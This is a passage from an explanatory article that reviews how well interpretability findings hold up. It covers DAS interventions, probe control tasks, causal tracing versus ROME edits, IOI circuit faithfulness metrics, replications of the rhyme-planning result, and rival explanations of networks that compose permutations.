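| The direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects, as expected if the model really uses the direction. In the MLP layer, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output removes most of the effect. Replacing the whole layer's activation even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. DAS also found an effective direction after Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

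Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended DAS, which several of them had developed. They rejected the word "illusion" because activations naturally vary in ways that have no effect once the next weights are applied, so a good direction may also have a part with no effect. They argued that the test would even reject the third hidden value in the toy network. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

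This calculation depends on using a vector shorter than length 1. The definition of a patch requires length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length gives 5, so the third value passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because this network's output weights respond to only one direction and both candidates reduce to it. The toy network therefore shows how a dormant pathway works, but it can't be used to check whether the test detects one.

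Wu and colleagues' objection about measurement is stronger. The MLP direction reduced the model's preference by 46.7% but changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues point out that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%, though the model's behaviour would be the same. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so three with an effect of this size could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticised a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts.

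The two sides largely agree about the layer itself. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and concluded that the residual stream carries information about name order but the MLP activations carry almost none. A researcher who relied only on the 46.7% figure would have wrongly placed that information in the MLP activations.

### What a probe can learn by itself

Probes have a related problem, which arises before anyone intervenes on the network. As the random copies of BERT showed, a probe can learn a task from traces of the input words alone. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Its main example was tagging each word as a noun, verb or one of 43 other types, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence,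 so "dog" might always be an adverb. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an added layer of 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point gain on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because it could learn random tags almost as well. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

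Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse a conclusion about the network. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task that gives each word a random label. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which suggests that the first layer represents them better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify from it.

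That explanation also shows a weakness of the measure, because the control score is supposed to reflect the probe alone but depends on how clearly the activations reveal each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations. A probe that needs to memorise a lot then gets a worse result, even if it ends up accurate.

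Control tasks remain in use, and Barez and colleagues still teach them. The random labels have to preserve any shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early steps succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting which step an activation came from. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same step. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

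Abdelhalim and colleagues found a different shortcut in the other half of their post-mortem. They trained models to predict the properties people associate with a thing, such as its appearance or category, from BERT's vector for the word. The score on one list of 541 concepts was 0.25, close to the 0.27 they got by predicting the list from itself with the same method. Both scores were low because the data are so sparse. The score was still 0.10 with the properties shuffled, compared with 0.01 with random numbers, so some of the apparent success came from the structure of the list.

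They also claim that shuffled properties did nearly as well as real ones, but the scores, 0.10 for shuffled and 0.25 for real, don't support that. When they gave each concept a random category, the score fell only to 0.23, which is not surprising because all the other properties stayed correct. The experiment shows that a raw score needs a floor and a ceiling for comparison. It doesn't settle how much information about the properties BERT's vectors contain.

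Selectivity does not measure whether a probe will work on different data, because the control task normally uses the same sentences as the real one. The BERT study illustrates the risk that a concept has a direction only within one dataset. A probe can find that direction, do well on new sentences from the dataset and beat its control, yet still fail on text from elsewhere. Linear probes have beaten sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, but a high score on familiar data is not evidence that they will work on unfamiliar data.

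### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Changing a language model's answer by editing one layer doesn't necessarily show that the layer stored the fact. Suppose a model knows that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and answers otherwise after such an edit. Researchers chose which layers to edit using a method called causal tracing, which adds noise to the words "The Space Needle" and then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. In one example, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The layers that bring the answer back when restored are presumed to contain the fact.

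ROME, an editing method, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. Its designers chose an early-to-middle layer because tracing effects were largest there on average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing and ROME agreed on individual facts. They traced 652 facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J and edited each fact at several layers. Many facts appeared to be stored well outside the layers usually edited.

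Edits still succeeded at layers where causal tracing had found little effect. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME achieved 99% of the maximum possible change at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Results within a layer varied so little that tracing had little to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the edited layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added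 the most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy input, which is almost the same task as tracing. These results come from short English statements of fact in two fairly small models.

Hase and colleagues concluded that causal tracing shows where information is during normal processing, while editing shows where an intervention can override it. Success in editing a layer therefore does not confirm that the fact was in that layer. They did not conclude that tracing is wrong. It had helped to show that the last word of the subject's name is important for recall, and ROME works better when it edits at that word.

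Makelov and colleagues propose how a ROME edit could work whether or not the edited MLP layer holds the fact. The edit is mathematically close to an intervention along one direction in that layer, and such an intervention can work through a dormant pathway. They built interventions that approximated ROME edits in another model, GPT2-XL. When they removed the part of each direction that the layer's output weights ignore, almost none of the effect remained.

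These cases all mistake information that is present, or a component that can change the output, for something the network normally uses. The toy network with hidden values (x, 0, x) contains an example of each. A probe would recover x perfectly from the first value, which the network never uses. Changing the second value would control the output, but in normal operation that value is always 0. To show that a network normally uses a component, researchers need evidence that the component varies on ordinary inputs and that the output depends on this variation.

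## Do published circuits hold up when others re-examine them?

A circuit is meant to show which components a network normally uses for a whole behaviour, from input to output. Researchers who re-examined well-known circuits mostly confirmed the original observations, but they often found weaker results when they changed the prompt wording, the model or the scoring method.

A finding about a circuit can fail to reproduce in the original setting or fail to generalise beyond it. It can also be sensitive to the metric, so that researchers reach different conclusions about the same circuit depending on how they measure it.

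In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced a published finding but found that it failed to generalise. Ortu and colleagues had studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", after which a model may repeat "Google" or recall "Apple", and had concluded that a few attention heads determine which answer it gives. They had reported keeping only facts that the model knew, but GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After correcting this, Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main findings on both original models. But the heads were far less specialised in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and the score of the false answer dropped markedly when the second sentence became a question.

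### How GPT-2 small picks a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues also used. GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that the right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by 3.56 on average. A difference of that size makes "Mary" e^3.56, or about 35, times as likely as "John".

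Wang and colleagues attributed most of this preference to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and another group copies the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, they ablated all the other heads, replacing each head's activation with its average over sentences of the same pattern but with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These averages still indicate that a name should come next, but not which name occurs twice.

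For circuits, researchers usually turn faithfulness into a number, the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference ÷ full model's logit difference) × 100%

The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, which is 0.46 less than the model's 3.56, so the circuit's faithfulness was 3.10 ÷ 3.56 = 87%.

Wang and colleagues knew that this did not prove the circuit complete. When they ablated the main heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They also searched for the set of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model drove the two furthest apart. The largest gap they found was 3.09, almost the size of the whole effect. A simpler circuit, which left out the compensating heads and those that work against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model, so the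 faithfulness score alone would have favored it over the fuller circuit.

The circuit did lead to a correct prediction: if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when a sentence repeats both names. With "Mary had a good day" inserted in the middle, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a sentence about John inserted instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admitted that people could have found such examples without the circuit.

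### How much of the 87% comes from the method?

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then scored the IOI circuit in several reasonable ways. They ablated either whole heads or only the individual connections outside the circuit. They replaced activations with either an average or the activation from a single other sentence (called resampling). They also either ablated at every word or spared each head at the words where the circuit is supposed to use it.

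Ablating connections gave substantially higher scores than ablating heads. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every word lowered the scores further. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, with specific connections at specific words, had a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit typically gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did.

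The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5 = 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by dividing first. Scores also varied widely between sentences. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is near zero, because the formula divides by it. An average of 87% can therefore include many sentences on which the circuit's logit difference is far smaller or larger than the model's.

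Even when a model's program is known, the correct circuit can depend on how connections are removed. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had written from a known program. One of them computes, at each point in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, so it seems to belong to the circuit. Resampling its value from another text changes nothing, because the third character is in third position in every text, so it seems not to belong. Both answers are right, because they differ over whether working out positions is part of the task. An earlier study had compared three automatic methods for finding circuits with the answer for zeros and found them imperfect, but all three matched the answer for resampling perfectly.

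This makes sensitivity to the metric a less serious problem. The IOI circuit did not become wrong when its score changed. But a faithfulness score means little without the procedure used to compute it, and scores from papers that used different procedures can't be safely compared.

### Kisses and necklaces

Averages also hide rare failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from their models. Besides IOI, they tested a circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a number greater than 32, and one for naming the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. For each task they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 prompts to resample from. They compared each circuit's output with the model's by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions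 are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Larger number | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The inputs on which the IOI circuit did worst often involved a kiss or a necklace. Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences but become active in romantic ones. This is a guess, and the dataset contained only eight kinds of object. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

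In the original IOI data, the sentence that supplied the replacement activations differed from the tested sentence only in its names. Here it could also differ in its object and place, so some of the divergence may come from added context that the circuit was never meant to handle. However, the romantic pattern was even clearer in earlier runs that used one fixed replacement sentence.

The IOI circuit usually gets the answer right on ordinary prompts. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran it on 100 new prompts with resampling, and it gave the model's answer 99% of the time. The circuit for Python documentation matched the model's answers only 34% of the time. The IOI circuit's output can still diverge widely from the model's on average, because a circuit can rank the right answer first while distorting the probabilities of everything else. The IOI circuit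 is far more reliable for predicting which name comes next than for reproducing the model's full output or guaranteeing a result on every sentence.

### Does another wording need another circuit?

All of these tests used sentences close to the original templates. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) changed the wording but kept the task. Their seven IOI variants included sentences with three people instead of two, sentences in the passive instead of the active voice, and sentences with single letters in place of names. For each variant, they used an automatic method to pick the 5% of connections that seemed most important, and ran the resulting circuit on the other variants.

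In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants had circuits that transferred in both directions. In six pairs, one variant's circuit worked on the other's sentences but not the reverse, and in the seventh neither circuit transferred. With two larger models included, 3 of 21 IOI pairs transferred both ways, 14 one way and 4 neither way. Across four tasks, 43 of 136 pairs transferred both ways, 86 one way and 7 neither way.

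The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence that a model handles one task by different mechanisms. A one-way transfer may only mean that the broader circuit contains the narrower one. Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than the sampling noise as a failure, so a circuit that still performed most of the task could fail. They tested newly found circuits, not the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. Their results cast more doubt on the idea that there is a single IOI circuit than on the original observations.

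Another of their experiments shows why the usual faithfulness score could not have revealed the problem. They found one circuit for sums, one for puzzles about which object is in which box, and one for a mixture of the two tasks. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches the model with the circuit ablated. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sums circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes and the boxes circuit scored 0.12 on the sums. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes, and most of its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. So a high faithfulness score is no evidence that a circuit describes one mechanism.

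Two circuits can also look different but implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models in Pythia, a family of open models in several sizes. They used common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections but worked on each other's words, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is therefore more informative than comparing diagrams.

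Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components, instead of only the chosen connections, could raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues had found the opposite for IOI, where testing individual connections gave the higher score, so no fixed correction will convert one kind of score into the other.

Some circuits have generalised across models. Tigges and others reported in 2024 that IOI circuits were consistent in Pythia models of different sizes, as Bayat Makou and colleagues note.

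### Can the score pick the better circuit?

Automatic methods use faithfulness scores to choose among thousands of possible circuits, so an unreliable score could lead them to choose a poor one. Geng and colleagues tested how often the worse of two equal-sized circuits gets the better score. They made variants of published circuits by swapping some connections for others. They scored each variant by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's, then checked how often the variant gave the same answer as the model on new prompts.

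In pairs of IOI variants, the one with fewer matching answers got the better score in 6.1% of cases with resampling, 24.7% with averages and 19.5% with zeros. They also ran four automatic methods on IOI and three other tasks. With resampling, the worse of two circuits from the same method got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

Most of these errors were small. In the wrongly ranked pairs from the automatic methods, the preferred circuit matched on average about 1 to 2 percentage points fewer answers than the other circuit. Some disagreement is inevitable, because a small change in probabilities can flip an answer and a large one may not. Zeros caused larger errors: for variants of the larger-number circuit, they led to the wrong choice in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

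Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to replacing everything outside a circuit. The remaining parts then receive inputs they would not normally get, and a circuit may score well because it handles those inputs well. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored the model's own signals at some of the excluded connections. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. They tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, so the result shows that altered signals can account for these errors, but not that they are the only cause. The check on new prompts also runs each circuit with the rest of the model replaced, which is a related weakness.

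### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The IOI circuit is in a small model that anyone can download. A more striking claim concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, studies how the model writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the poem opens with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude's next line ends in "a starving rabbit". A model could improvise such a rhyme, choosing the word only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could plan, choosing the word first and writing a line that leads to it.

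The evidence for planning came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It approximates what a model's MLP layers compute, using latents that can contribute to several later layers. Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these latents and injected one for "green" at one position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting a new word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems.

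Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this experiment in full, because the model and the transcoder are private. Jacopin therefore tried the same kind of intervention on four small open models in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), using six public transcoders in seven combinations. The two protocols also differ in ways other than model size.

| | Original experiment | Jacopin's test |
|---|---|---|
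| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B |
| Transcoder | Private, 30 million latents | Public, far fewer latents |
| Choice of latents | Traced back from a finished line | Picked by the words they promote |
| Prompt | Ends at the line break | Ends just before the rhyme; at the line break in later tests |
| Strength of steering | Not documented | Eight strengths |

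The choice of latents matters most. Choosing latents by the words they promote favours those that make the model produce a word immediately, and may miss any that represent a word to use later.

The intervention again worked at only one position, but this was the final token of the prompt, right before the rhyme, in six of the seven combinations and one token earlier in the seventh. It had no effect at the line break. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Random latents also tended to have their largest effect at the final token, although it was much smaller. The position may therefore show only where an intervention most directly influences the next word.

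Because a prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves a model little to plan, Jacopin ended other prompts at the line break, steered the models there, and let them write the whole line. In the main Gemma experiment, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. The steering did not have the same effect on the rhyme. For example, the line "Around the beach he soon found out" keeps the poem's original rhyme.

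Whether steering appears to work in this experiment also depends on the metric. By the measure Jacopin had fixed in advance, steering looks modestly successful, with 38 lines ending in the injected rhyme against 21 without steering. That measure also counts lines that begin with "around" and repeat it at the end. When lines in which "around" appeared before the last word are excluded, the figures are 4 with steering and 20 without. Jacopin made this second count after seeing the data and labels it exploratory.

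Unlike these tests, activation patching doesn't depend on having found the right latents. Jacopin took pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third, which set the rhyme. He copied Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break, in every layer, from one poem into the other, and the model then wrote the fourth line. The line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 at baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%, so it rules out anything near the original 70% for this model and these prompts.

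Jacopin nevertheless calls the result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". The models may be too small to plan, they may represent a plan in a form the tools miss, or they may improvise. An earlier version of the paper concluded that they improvise, but Jacopin withdrew that conclusion after reviewers objected that failing to find a plan does not show there is none. Jacopin is right to be cautious. The patch also left the word that set the rhyme in place, so a model that uses this word near the end of the next line would keep the old rhyme regardless of what the patch changed at the line break.

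### Planning in larger models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found something close to that in Qwen3 models. Their conclusion is more guarded than Jacopin suggests in citing them as having reproduced rhyme planning. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word both causes the model to produce that word (forward planning) and shapes the words in between so that they lead to it (backward planning).

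A short task met both conditions. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". The two smallest of the five models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" where it was correct. Latents for "accountant" were already active at "is". Ablating such latents made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many errors.

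With couplets, the larger models planned forward but hardly backward. Hanna and Ameisen steered the latents for one rhyme towards another at the end of the first line. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, against a normal success rate of about 60%. To test whether the model had also written the rest of the second line to fit the new rhyme, they removed the line's last word and let the steered model supply it. The model was no more likely to find the new rhyme after a line written under steering than after the original line. This may be because, in the circuit they traced, the model begins the second line with little preparation and receives information about the rhyme from the end of the first line only towards the end of the second.

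Further evidence, though only from probes, points to model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word from activations at the line break and at the first word after it. In Gemma 3, the line break's advantage over that word grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, only the largest model showed a clear advantage.

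Size cannot be the whole explanation, because *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost as large. No outsider has yet been able to rerun the experiment on Claude, so the original finding has not been independently tested. It has partly generalised to some larger open models, but not to the smallest ones. Jacopin's patching test needs no transcoder and would work on any open model that can rhyme reliably, so researchers could use it to look for the smallest model in which the line break controls the rhyme.

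## How could two teams explain the same small network differently?

Two teams analyzed small networks that compose permutations and described different algorithms. Disputes about these networks should be much easier to settle than disputes about GPT-2 small, because nobody can run GPT-2 small on every possible text or know in advance which algorithm it learned. A network that composes permutations can have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, it has only 14,400 possible inputs, and mathematicians understand the task completely.

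### Permutations, parity and cosets

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed number of objects. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to rearrange five cards in a row. Composing two permutations means carrying out one and then the other, and the result is always another permutation. The order matters. If we swap the first two cards of ABCDE and then reverse the row, we get EDCAB, but if we reverse the row first, we get DECBA. With this operation, the 120 permutations form a group called S₅. The network receives two permutations, x and y, and must output the result of doing y first and then x, which is written xy.

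A permutation is even if it takes an even number of swaps to produce, and odd otherwise. Reversing five cards takes two swaps, so it is even. Composing two even or two odd permutations gives an even one, and composing one of each gives an odd one, just as when adding even and odd whole numbers.

A subgroup is a set of permutations in which composing any two members gives a member of the set. One example is the 24 permutations that leave the first card where it is. If we follow each of them with the same extra permutation, say one that moves the first card to fifth place, we get a coset. This coset contains all 24 permutations that move the first card to fifth place, and there are five such cosets, one for each place where the first card can end up. If we apply the extra permutation before them instead, we get a different kind of coset, which groups permutations by which card ends up in first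 place. The even permutations also form a subgroup, whose two cosets are the even and the odd permutations.

### The matrix account

Mathematicians often study a group by assigning a square matrix ρ(x) to each element x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy), meaning that multiplying the matrices matches composing the elements. This assignment is called a representation, and it is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller ones. The sign representation of S₅ assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. Another representation assigns each permutation a 5×5 matrix of zeros and ones that records where each card moves. Removing the part that is the same for every permutation leaves the 4×4 "standard" representation, which is irreducible.

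In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and compares the product with every possible answer z. The score for z is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z. If z is correct, ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹) is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

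Chughtai and colleagues' main network appeared to use the sign and standard representations. The traces explained 84.8% of the variance in its output scores, and using only the traces lowered its test loss, a measure of error, by 70%. Its input weights consisted almost entirely of entries from the matrices of these two representations. In the hidden layer, 7 neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard one, and 2 were always off. When the team ablated the part of the hidden activations that matched the standard matrix of xy, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from random guessing. Ablating the parts that matched only x or only y made no difference. They found the same pattern in two architectures and seven groups.

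These tests showed that the matrix entries were present and that the output depended on them. They did not show how the hidden neurons could multiply two 4×4 matrices when each neuron only adds up its inputs and applies a ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. Chughtai and colleagues worked out this step only for 1×1 matrices.

### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the setup and trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. Their plots of neurons' sums before the ReLU showed that x and y each contributed only a few distinct values. Each value depended only on which coset of some subgroup the permutation belonged to.

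The simplest case is a neuron that computes ReLU(s_left − s_right), where s_left and s_right are the signs of x and y (1 for even, −1 for odd).

| x | y | s_left − s_right | Neuron's output | xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 − (−1) = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

(The worked cases in the paper swap the outputs of the last two rows, though its diagram is correct.) An output of 2 means that xy is odd. An output of 0 doesn't determine whether xy is odd or even, because xy is even in only two of the three remaining cases. A second neuron, ReLU(s_right − s_left), outputs 2 in the remaining odd case, so the two outputs sum to 0 when xy is even and 2 when it is odd.

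Other neurons track where cards go. Suppose a neuron helps determine whether xy moves card 1 to place 5. Let k be the place y moves card 1 to, and let m be the place whose card x moves to place 5. Card 1 ends up in place 5 exactly when k = m. The neuron assigns the values v = 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5 and computes ReLU(v(m) − v(k)). This is 0 whenever k = m, so a positive output rules out every answer that puts card 1 in place 5. With neurons for all 25 combinations of card and place, the network can find the answer by elimination.

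The matrix account passed its own tests because the two algorithms give closely related scores. With the 5×5 matrices, the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹) is the number of cards that xy and z move to the same place. Each match means that xy and z share a coset, such as "card 1 ends up in place 5". Counting shared cosets therefore gives the same score as multiplying the matrices and taking the trace. The standard representation gives that score minus one. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this link, so the 84.8% figure is not evidence for one algorithm over the other.

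They had their own evidence that the cosets mattered. When they removed every neuron that failed a loose test for depending on cosets, accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 networks and stayed at 98% or above in the other two. Neurons tied to the same coset also had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. The average was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type, even though such neurons often shared a representation. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the 1×1 case of the sign representation.

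### The intervention that seemed to decide it

Stander and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, so that a neuron computes |v(m) − v(k)|. Under the coset account, this should lower the loss because the output is now 0 only when k = m. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, and they argued that the matrix account did not predict this drop.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, like a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and the set containing just 0, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. The table gives the average accuracy over 128 networks for each task.

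| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of x's embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The absolute value again lowered the loss, from 0.071 to 0.0045. ReLU(u) equals (u + |u|)/2. In the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose for permutations, the u/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, leaving only |u|/2. Using |u| instead roughly doubles the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident. None of these interventions distinguished between the two accounts. They could have refuted the coset account, but the fact that it passed them was only weak evidence for it.

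### What both teams had missed

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons worked together. Their account is easiest to picture with four cards, each assigned to a corner of a regular tetrahedron. Every permutation of the cards then corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners, and the matrices of these movements form a representation. For five cards, the shape has five corners in four dimensions.

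The values v in the coset neuron are the corners' heights along one chosen direction. They come from a matrix representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, but each of the neuron's two inputs depends only on which corner a permutation selects, and this produces the cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they have both properties the earlier teams had reported.

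In the unified account, all the neurons for a representation share one set of heights, and every combination of card and place has a neuron. When the neuron for card 1 and place 5 is active, it lowers the scores of all answers that put card 1 in place 5, relative to the other answers. The correct answer never receives a penalty, because k = m for each of its five cards. For a wrong answer, the five values of m and the five values of k each include every place once, so the differences v(m) − v(k) add up to zero. At least one card has k ≠ m, so if the heights are all different, at least one difference is positive and the answer receives a penalty. If each neuron had its own heights, the differences would not have to cancel, and a wrong answer could avoid a penalty. The coset account did not rule this out.

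The unified account also explained a puzzling result from the first study, that networks learned the standard representation much more often than another 4×4 one. The smallest suitable set of corners has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard one and 100 for the other.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with compact proofs. A program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but the guaranteed accuracy may then be 0%. Running the network on all 14,400 inputs would give the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful only if it gives a good guarantee with less computation.

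The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. In the unified account, the correct answer leads by the same margin for every input, so one run is enough to find it. The program then calculates how much the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that margin. If the margin is 10 and the differences could remove at most 6 for a given input, the real network must be right on that input. If they could remove 12, the program has proved nothing about that input.

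They trained 100 networks on S₅. Checking every input took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, while the proof based on the unified account took 0.75 seconds. On inspection, the account fit 55 of the networks. For these, the proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 91.7%, and at least 95% for 45 of them. It guaranteed essentially nothing about the 45 networks that the account did not fit. Some of those had neurons that measured heights along different directions, and others lacked some of the required neurons. Yet all 100 networks had the properties the two earlier teams reported.

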